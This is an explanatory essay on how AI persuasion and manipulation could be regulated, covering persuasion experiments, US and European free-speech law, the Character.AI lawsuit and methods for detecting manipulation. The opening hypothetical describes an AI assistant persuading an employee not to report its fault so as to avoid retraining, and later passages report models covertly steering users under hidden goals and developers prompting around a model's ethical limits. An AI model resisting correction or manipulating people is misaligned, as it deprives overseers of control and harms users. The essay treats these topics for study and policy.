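In the fifth case, an AI system persuades someone in a way no company wanted. For example, an office AI assistant might persuade an employee not to report a fault in it, to avoid being retrained. Nobody bought anything, and the operator is among the victims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar danger, that an AI system with the wrong objectives could sway the people who audit it. The FTC can't sue an AI system. It could sue the operator if the assistant deceived customers, even unintentionally, but that covers few of the worrying cases. If someone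 runs a downloaded copy at home, there may be no business to sue.

### Can a chatbot change how people vote?

The political gap matters more now that AI systems can out-argue professional persuaders. Hackenburg's team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI system or a person. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

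The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points compared with the control chat. Every group of human persuaders did worse:

| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

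The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best-performing persuaders could win £1,000. For coaching, 43 of them used a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved by only one point, which could have been due to chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants' sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims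 were false.

This is partly reassuring, because giving people facts and arguments is not in itself manipulation. But a political party needs no evidence before its chatbot says that a new tax will halve hospital waiting times, although a shop needs evidence before its assistant says that capsules lower blood pressure.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

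The participants had all agreed to take part in a paid study, and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes, longer than most voters would give a party's chatbot. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

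Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion closer to what a company could do in secret. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a two-way question about the policy, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

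The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an argument. That is a good reason not to apply the 13 points from the British experiments to a whole electorate. It is less reassuring about a company that wanted to influence people, because the covert chatbot tried to persuade people only when the topic arose naturally, and a company could have its assistant raise the topic more often. The experiment also covered only one policy. People may defend their views on economic policy more firmly than their taste in novels, which might explain why covert assistants were much better at promoting books.

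If the groups were about equal in size, a 1-point shift is hard to distinguish from no effect. A real shift of that size could still matter in a close election, since it would amount to half a million people among 50 million voters who use the same assistant.

The closest evidence on party advocacy comes from an experiment published in *Nature* and described in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for her. But Tadepalli sees no evidence of such effects outside experiments (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026). Hackenburg's team says campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with voters, but this does not show that the messages work.

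### When does a chatbot's answer count as advertising?

Congress could not simply extend advertising law to party politics. US constitutional law protects commercial speech less than other speech, and does not protect misleading commercial speech at all, so the government can punish a false advertisement much more easily than a false political claim.

The clearest example of commercial speech is an offer to sell something. Messages that combine selling with other content are harder to classify. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a condom manufacturer's pamphlets about venereal disease. It treated them as commercial because they mentioned the company's products, the company had a financial motive, and it admitted that they were advertisements. A financial motive alone would not have been enough, since newspapers also want to make money.

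The health shop assistant's recommendation of the shop's capsules is probably commercial speech, but the same advice probably isn't if it comes from a general-purpose assistant that earns nothing from it. A companion chatbot's operator may have a financial motive when the chatbot says "You're leaving already?", but the sentence doesn't offer anything for sale, so a court could well give it full protection. The offer of a voice plan to the bereaved woman is commercial speech even though it also mentions her lonely nights.

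The voice plan offer is truthful, so the government would still need a good reason to restrict it. *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980) supplies the usual test. During a fuel shortage, New York had stopped electricity companies from running advertisements that encouraged people to use more power, and it kept the ban after the shortage ended. The Supreme Court considered four questions:

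1. Is the speech about something lawful, and is it free of anything misleading? If not, the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Does the restriction go further than necessary?

Saving energy was a substantial interest and the ban advanced it, but New York lost on the fourth question because the ban also covered advertisements for efficient appliances. The Court has since required a reasonable fit between a rule and its purpose, not the narrowest possible rule.

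If a state barred companion apps from selling upgrades to a user for 30 days after the app learns that someone close to them has died, it would have a close precedent. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, a rule that made lawyers wait 30 days before writing to accident victims or their families to offer their services. The Florida Bar supported its rule with a two-year study. A state would need similar evidence about companion apps, and the farewell experiments would not be enough because they tested neither grief nor sales.

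The Supreme Court's 2011 ruling in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* counts against such rules. Vermont had restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records that showed drug companies what each doctor prescribed, because salespeople used them to tailor their pitches. The Court struck down the restrictions, partly because they singled out marketing, and it rejected "the fear that speech might persuade" as a reason to silence speech. Utah's limits on using a patient's words to customise advertisements look somewhat similar. Utah could reply that what someone tells a mental health chatbot is far more private than a doctor's prescribing habits. The Court also suggested that Vermont's case would have been stronger had it protected the records more consistently.

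### Required labels and protected lies

Courts are more lenient when a law makes a company add information. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure, holding that a state can require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

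A "Sponsored" label on a paid recommendation should pass this test easily, and so should a notice that a companion is an AI. A warning that companions harm teenagers' mental health would be more likely to be struck down. In November 2025, a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that made social media companies tell minors about the health effects of using their platforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). The judge applied strict scrutiny, a test that most laws fail (Mealey's, *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute*, 2025). It requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive way of serving it.

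The US Constitution usually protects even lies when they are told outside commerce. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor. Federal law made this a crime, but the Supreme Court struck it down in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Four justices refused to recognise a general exception to free speech protection for false statements, and suggested that the government publish a searchable list of real medal holders instead. Federal appeals courts later struck down laws in Minnesota and Ohio against false campaign statements.

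A law against false political claims by chatbots would therefore probably fail, however persuasive the chatbots are. But fraud remains punishable even when the speech is otherwise well protected. In *Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court let Illinois sue fundraisers who had allegedly misled donors about how much of their money would reach a veterans' charity. ICLE stresses that the government bears the full burden of proof in such a case and must show more than a false statement. A political party would face more legal risk if its chatbot lied about where donations went than if it lied about waiting times.

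### Are a chatbot's answers speech at all?

The constitutional objections are much weaker if a chatbot's answers are not protected speech. ICLE argues that they are protected, and relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts, but most of the justices agreed that a company engages in protected expression when it decides which posts to include in its main feed. ICLE says an AI company makes similar editorial choices when it selects training material and sets policies for its model's answers. It also cites court rulings that protected search results, including one that let the Chinese search engine Baidu leave out pro-democracy material. Barthold (2026) also argues, in *AI and the First Amendment*, that AI output is speech and not conduct, and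 that treating it otherwise would let the government decide which answers AI may give.

*Moody* supports this argument less firmly for some chatbots than for others. The majority said it was not considering feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, questioned whether a person has made an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to an AI. A company that writes detailed rules about how its assistant should discuss abortion has a good claim to editorial judgment, but one that trained its companion chatbot to say whatever keeps people talking would struggle to identify a message it had chosen.

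Another argument does not depend on who the speaker is. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post, without deciding whether the foreign governments that sent it had any rights. Dobson Santiago applies the same reasoning to chatbots in *The Listener's First Amendment*, arguing that a person who reads and weighs an answer has an interest in receiving it, whatever produced it. The government may still regulate how a company builds its system, provided the regulation isn't really a way of punishing ideas.

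That limit is hard to apply to a chatbot, as Dobson Santiago admits. A lawnmower without a blade guard is defective whatever its maker says about it, but if a company builds a companion chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with intimate messages, the defect is what the chatbot says.

The listener's interest in hearing what an AI says seems strong when a voter asks an assistant about tax policy, and much weaker when a user has said goodbye eight times. In 1970 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let people stop a company from sending them more mail, reasoning that nobody has a right to press ideas on an unwilling recipient. A rule against AI companions delaying adults who have clearly said goodbye could rest on the same principle, and a court would not have to decide whether the companion's pleas are speech.

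### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The main test of these arguments was Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Character Technologies replied that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's output. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief that the output was not speech because a statistical process had produced it without human intent or expressive purpose. The clinic compared this with copyright law, which does not protect works that no human created.

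In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the lawsuit continue. She agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

Conway's ruling on Florida's deceptive practices law matters more for advertising law. She let Garcia pursue a claim based partly on characters that insisted they were real people and others that were labelled as therapists. Goldman (2025) objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this is the service's content, not its marketing. If other courts agree with Conway, regulators could use consumer protection law against what a chatbot says even when it is not promoting anything.

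Goldman, a law professor, thinks the ruling on speech is plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech. He also rejects the distinction between design and content, arguing that a court can't discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His criticism of the speech ruling is fairly convincing for the chatbot's messages. His objection to separating design from content is less convincing for age checks, because a court can assess them without reading any conversations.

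The free speech group FIRE had urged a higher court to review the decision, but the parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court did. That October, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* described a federal case in which a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University was fighting the same free speech defence. By early December there seemed to be no appellate ruling on whether a chatbot's answers are speech.

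Rulings on social media laws suggest how courts may treat new chatbot laws. In December 2025, a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against features that platforms know can be harmful (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025). Two months later, another judge blocked Virginia's daily limits on minors' social media use (DLA Piper, 2026), which the state had defended as protection from "addictive features" (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026). California's default two-hour daily limit on children's use of companion chatbots looks vulnerable to a similar challenge.

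Not all the decisions favour the companies. In March 2026 a federal appeals court overturned large parts of an order that had blocked California's rules on designing online services for children, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026). Nearly all of these rulings are preliminary, and none decides how much protection a conversation with a machine should receive.

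### Free expression in Europe

European governments have more room than American ones to restrict commercial persuasion. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the United Kingdom, protects commercial as well as political expression, but it allows restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as protecting health or the rights of others. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a restriction is proportionate, and usually gives governments more latitude over advertising than over political debate. A ban on AI companions that plead with users not to leave would therefore have a better chance of surviving a court challenge in Europe.

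Even political advertising gets less protection in Europe than in the United States. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights voted nine to eight to uphold Britain's ban on paid political advertisements on television and radio, which an animal rights group had challenged. The majority accepted that wealthy groups could otherwise buy too much influence over public debate, but it also gave weight to the animal rights group's ability to campaign online. A similar ban on political chatbots may be harder to defend, because it would restrict one of the alternatives that made the broadcasting ban acceptable.

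## How could a regulator find and prove manipulation in private conversations?

A regulator has to find manipulation before free speech becomes an obstacle to acting on it. Finding it is hard when only the customer and the provider can see the conversation, and the customer may even think the advice was good.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who asks an AI assistant whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher, and mentions that money is extremely tight. With no sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. A real customer would see only that advice, and a regulator would have to work out where it came from.

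### Complaints and test accounts

A customer who regrets taking the voucher might complain and attach the chat. A regulator can collect complaints easily and use them to decide where to look. But people can't complain about manipulation they haven't noticed, so the most skilful manipulation may produce the fewest complaints. In the book experiment, few people noticed unlabelled promotion, and even fewer did when the assistant hid its intent.

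Investigators can also pose as customers. In 2023 New Mexico's attorney general had staff open Facebook and Instagram accounts posing as children under 14. The staff reported receiving explicit material and being contacted by adults seeking it, according to PYMNTS, and the state then sued Meta. An investigator could test the airline with pairs of chats that differ in one sentence, with the customer saying "money is extremely tight" in one and "money is not an issue" in the other. If the assistant recommended the voucher mostly to customers short of money, that would be good evidence that it targets them.

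Tests run from new accounts may miss how a companion chatbot behaves after a user has confided in it for six months. Test results also go out of date quickly. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot moderated 90% of English prompts in a set of election-related tests, but only 30% when the tests were repeated. An investigator should therefore record the date and the full exchange, and expect the company to reply that it has since changed the product.

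### Instructions, training and internal experiments

The airline's instruction about vouchers would be in its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any customer writes to it. A regulator that obtained the prompt would have strong evidence of the company's purpose.

In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products and found that 34 contained at least one instruction that worked against users. One told a chatbot to "cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction without the user asking". Another, which the auditors considered borderline, told a chatbot never to suggest ending the conversation. Many of these instructions had little to do with persuasion, such as those telling coding assistants to act without asking first. The prompts also came from online collections of leaked or published ones, so a court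 would want the company's own copy.

A model may not follow its instructions, so the regulator needs to see some of the assistant's answers as well as the instructions. Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models with instructions to push a company's preferred option. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1% of replies, whatever form the instruction took. Google's Gemini models did so in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies when the researchers gave them the goal openly.

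The system prompt may also contain no evidence of manipulation. If the airline had trained its assistant by rewarding it whenever a customer accepted a voucher, the assistant might have learned to mention money worries without being told to. Records of what the company rewarded would show that it wanted customers to accept vouchers, but not that anyone wanted the assistant to persuade them by mentioning money worries.

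Internal experiments may be the best evidence, because they can show both what a product does to people and that the company knew about it. New Mexico used Meta's internal experiments in its case against the company. A 2020 presentation had arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". A 2022 presentation reported that 7.4% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week were on it late at night, at times likely to cut into most people's sleep. A 2019 document recorded that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers.

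In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times, which led to a penalty of $375 million at $5,000 per violation. According to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or who would not have used it had they known. This method could suit AI cases because jurors can estimate the number of people from the evidence without reading each person's conversations.

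The FTC can demand similar material without suing anyone. In its 2025 inquiry into companion chatbots, it also asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they approve characters and what they do with personal information from chats.

### What conversation logs show and what they cost

Logs are the only direct record of what an assistant told real customers. They can show how often and at what point in the conversation it mentioned money worries, and whether customers then took the voucher.

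They are much less useful for showing who was responsible. Jiang and colleagues trained software to identify replies that exploited something the customer had disclosed. Given both the customer's message and a reply that pushed one option, it was right 83% of the time. But when the researchers had told the assistant to hide its goal, the software could barely tell whether a push came from the company or from the model's own habits. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 53 on commercial models it had not seen in training. Two people who tried the same task on 50 replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training raised the software's score to 84, so the problem may be partly solvable.

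Software of this kind would also raise many false alarms if manipulation were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are manipulative and a detector correctly classifies 83% of each kind. It would find 83 of the manipulative conversations and wrongly flag 1,683 others, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. Someone would have to read the flagged conversations, many of which would be intimate.

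Courts have ordered companies to hand over logs on a large scale. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to news organisations and other copyright plaintiffs. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the court relied on three safeguards: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI keeps, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the parties could use the data. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations, but the judge held that the court did not have to choose the least intrusive method.

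Removing names may not protect someone who has described their job, their town and their divorce in one chat. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* also objects that ChatGPT's users had no part in the case and no chance to defend their conversations. Users' privacy is already fairly poor. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 AI chat platforms and found that 21 leaked the titles of conversations to outside trackers, while nine leaked users' exact words. Users still have a good privacy argument against a regulator, even when the company's own argument is weak because it shares data this freely.

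### Turning the copy test into an experiment

To copy-test an assistant, a regulator could give people a task and have them talk to the assistant themselves. Half of them, chosen at random, would use the airline's assistant as customers do. The others would use the same version with only the voucher instruction removed. Researchers would then compare what the two groups chose, what they believed the voucher was worth, and whose interests they thought the assistant was serving.

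Because the test measures the effect of the instruction, the assistant's wording could vary between conversations, and nobody would have to judge a stranger's transcript. A difference in what the groups believed would be evidence of deception, and a difference in what they chose would help to prove materiality. If the company had trained its commercial aim into the model, though, removing an instruction would not remove the aim. The regulator would then need a version of the model from before that training.

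A regulator could start cheaply by testing an assistant with simulated users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots by having a language model play 30 kinds of user with mental health vulnerabilities. Each simulated user talked to each chatbot three times for up to ten turns, which produced 810 conversations. A regulator could simulate customers who are short of money in much the same way to find out what the assistant does. It would still need real people to find out what customers believe. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study with more than 18,000 human judgments of advertisements in AI answers, even the most consistent AI judges reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

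The choice of requests used to test an assistant can decide the result. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. Adding a request of about thirty tokens (word fragments) to the user's message removed the bias towards sponsored products in every model, with harmful products as the main exception. A company could choose requests that make its assistant look innocent, and a regulator could do the opposite. Both sides should agree on the requests beforehand and base them on real customer requests.

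### How many conversations are enough?

To show that an assistant does something at all, a regulator needs to catch it once. Suppose the airline's assistant exploits money worries in 1% of its conversations. The chance that a random conversation is clean is 0.99, and the chance that *n* independent conversations are all clean is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad conversation, that figure must be no more than 0.05:

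*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The regulator therefore needs 299 conversations. It would expect to find about three manipulative ones, enough to prove that the conduct occurs but only enough for a rough estimate of the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

Test accounts can greatly reduce the number of chats investigators need. If only 2% of the airline's customers mention money trouble, and the assistant exploits it in half of those chats, the conduct appears in 1% of all chats. Investigators who mention money trouble every time would have a 97% chance of seeing the conduct within five chats, without reading any customer's messages.

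Comparing two groups usually takes more people. The standard formula for the number in each group is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² ÷ (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of each group that choose the sponsored product, and *p̄* is their average. The square roots measure how much the results would vary by chance. The number 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a test of two identical assistants would wrongly show a difference one time in 20. The number 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference of the expected size if it exists, at 80%.

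The table starts from the 22.4% of people who chose a sponsored book with ordinary search in the book experiment:

| Share choosing the sponsored product | Rise from 22.4% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 61.2%, as with active persuasion | 38.8 points | 25 |
| 32.4% | 10 points | About 310 |
| 27.4% | 5 points | About 1,170 |
| 23.4% | 1 point | About 27,700 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A regulator could detect very strong steering with 50 people, but the estimate would be crude. With two groups of 25, a measured rise of 39 points could reflect a true rise of anywhere from about 14 to 64 points. Detecting a five-point effect takes more than 2,300 people, but an effect of that size would still produce 50,000 extra sponsored purchases if the assistant advised a million shoppers.

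### Google DeepMind's experiments and DarkBench

Google DeepMind has run experiments on this scale. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. Participants first gave a view, such as how to divide a sum of money between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, while the others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as guilt, fear and false urgency, in half of these conversations, and not to deceive people or invent facts in the rest.

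The table shows how many people switched to the side that the cards or the model favoured, among those who started on the other side. The percentages come from the paper's raw counts.

| Subject | Read cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the public policy conversations, the model used a manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers had asked it to, compared with 8.8% when they had not. But the extra manipulation changed hardly any more minds in policy or finance. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with slightly less persuasion, while casting doubt on people's surroundings was associated with slightly more. In the finance studies, 60% to 62% of people who talked to the AI put their own bonus money into their chosen strategy, compared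 with 52% of those who read cards instead.

In a case about Gemini, a regulator could use these results to show that the model can change people's financial decisions when told to, and that Google knew it. They would not show that any company had told its assistant to do this. Nobody lost money on a bad fund, because the researchers had invented the funds. The study's design also makes it hard to attribute the difference to manipulation. The control group read cards instead of talking to a neutral assistant, so conversation itself may explain part of the difference, and a defendant could argue that ordinary arguments explain the rest. The defence would also challenge the AI judge that counted the manipulative techniques, which was right on about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human reviewers on only 57% of difficult ones.

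The earlier benchmark *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) needed no human participants. The researchers sent 660 prompts to 14 models and had other models check the replies for six dark patterns, such as favouring the developer's own products or posing as the user's friend. They found a dark pattern in 48% of replies on average, ranging from 30% for the best model to 61% for the worst. But they had written the prompts to provoke this behaviour, and one of the six categories was simply harmful content. They also could not test the private system prompts that real products use. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how often customers meet dark patterns. A regulator could use such a benchmark to decide which products to investigate first, but it would be weak evidence against any one of them.

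*AI Watchdog* (2026) goes further by measuring what people do. The study placed dark patterns at fixed points in longer conversations and gave participants a decision to make after each one. A regulator could cite such results to show that a tactic works, but would still have to prove that the company used it, because the researchers supplied the manipulation in the experiment.

### Who answers for the conduct?

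Suppose an insurer pays the airline to have its assistant recommend travel insurance, and the airline uses a model from an AI developer. The assistant tells an anxious customer that only this policy will let them sleep before the flight.

The airline is the obvious defendant because it chose the assistant's instructions and offered the assistant to customers. A company can break Section 5 without meaning to mislead anyone. Lin and colleagues describe a criminal case in which a Shanghai court similarly held developers responsible for the instructions they gave an AI companion that produced prohibited content. The court sent two developers to prison after finding that they had written system prompts to get round the model's ethical limits.

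The insurer's liability depends on what it paid for. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, advertisers can be liable for misleading statements in endorsements they pay for. If the insurer wrote or approved the line about sleep, it would have little defence. If it paid only for a mention and the airline's assistant added the pressure itself, the case against the insurer is weaker, though it could still be liable for a hidden sponsorship it had arranged.

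The model's developer is the hardest party to hold liable. As with Rytr, the FTC might decide that the developer had no reason to know that a particular customer would misuse its tool. But the agency still pursues some suppliers. Mufarrige cites the FTC's settlement with Paddle, a payment company that agreed to pay $5 million over allegations that it had helped deceptive tech-support schemes. A developer would be closer to Paddle's position if it kept selling a model after its own tests showed that the model exploits anxious customers when given an ordinary sales goal. It could not easily argue that the problem was unavoidable, since two of the OpenAI models that Jiang and colleagues tested showed no significant tendency to target vulnerable customers.

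Companies may also try to rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice, the state avoided this defense by suing over Meta's own product design. An AI company would struggle to argue that a sentence its own model wrote was someone else's post. It would have a better argument if the assistant had only repeated an advertiser's text.

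### Proposals for making manipulation easier to prove

Lin and colleagues want independent auditors to examine system prompts in confidence before a product's release and to certify those that meet a common standard. A law could go further and require the adapted copy test for any assistant with a commercial goal. The main objection is that a good result may not hold later or in other settings. The effects in the DeepMind studies differed between subjects and between countries, and an airline could add a sentence about vouchers to its system prompt the day after passing the test. Repeating the test after every change would be too expensive for a small business, so the law would have to require a new test only after large changes, such as a new model or a new commercial goal.

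A public archive of sponsored answers would let rivals and journalists look for manipulation again, as they do with television commercials. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model, since it makes the largest platforms publish the advertisements they carry, who paid for them and the main targeting criteria. The Act keeps recipients' personal data out of these archives, but in a conversation that data can be the evidence of manipulation. The customer's remark about money makes the voucher advice manipulative, and if the archive leaves the remark out, the answer looks like an ordinary recommendation. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms instead make companies register their assistants' commercial goals. That protects privacy much better, but a company that hides a goal from its customers may also leave it off the register.

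The law could also require a company to keep each version of its model, its system prompts, its training rewards and its contracts with sponsors for several years, along with a small sample of chats for a much shorter time. A regulator that can run the assistant again doesn't need most of the conversations, and storing all of them would create a huge collection of secrets for thieves, litigants and governments to go after. The law should also require some testing, because a duty only to keep existing studies would give companies a reason to stop doing them. The documents that hurt Meta existed because Meta had studied its users.

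The most ambitious proposal is a duty of loyalty, like the one lawyers owe their clients. An assistant under this duty could not recommend a $150 voucher to someone who needed a $420 refund, even if the airline had instructed it to. Proof would be simpler too, because the regulator could compare the advice with the customer's stated needs and would not have to show what the customer believed. The main objection is that an assistant that earns commission always has a conflict of interest. Letting users waive the duty by clicking "I agree" would leave almost nobody protected, but a duty they could not waive might end most advertising in assistants. The duty makes more sense for an assistant that a company presents as a personal adviser than for one on an airline's website, where most people expect some selling. Even then, a court would have to decide what loyalty requires, such as whether a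 companion chatbot breaches the duty by talking to a lonely user until four in the morning.
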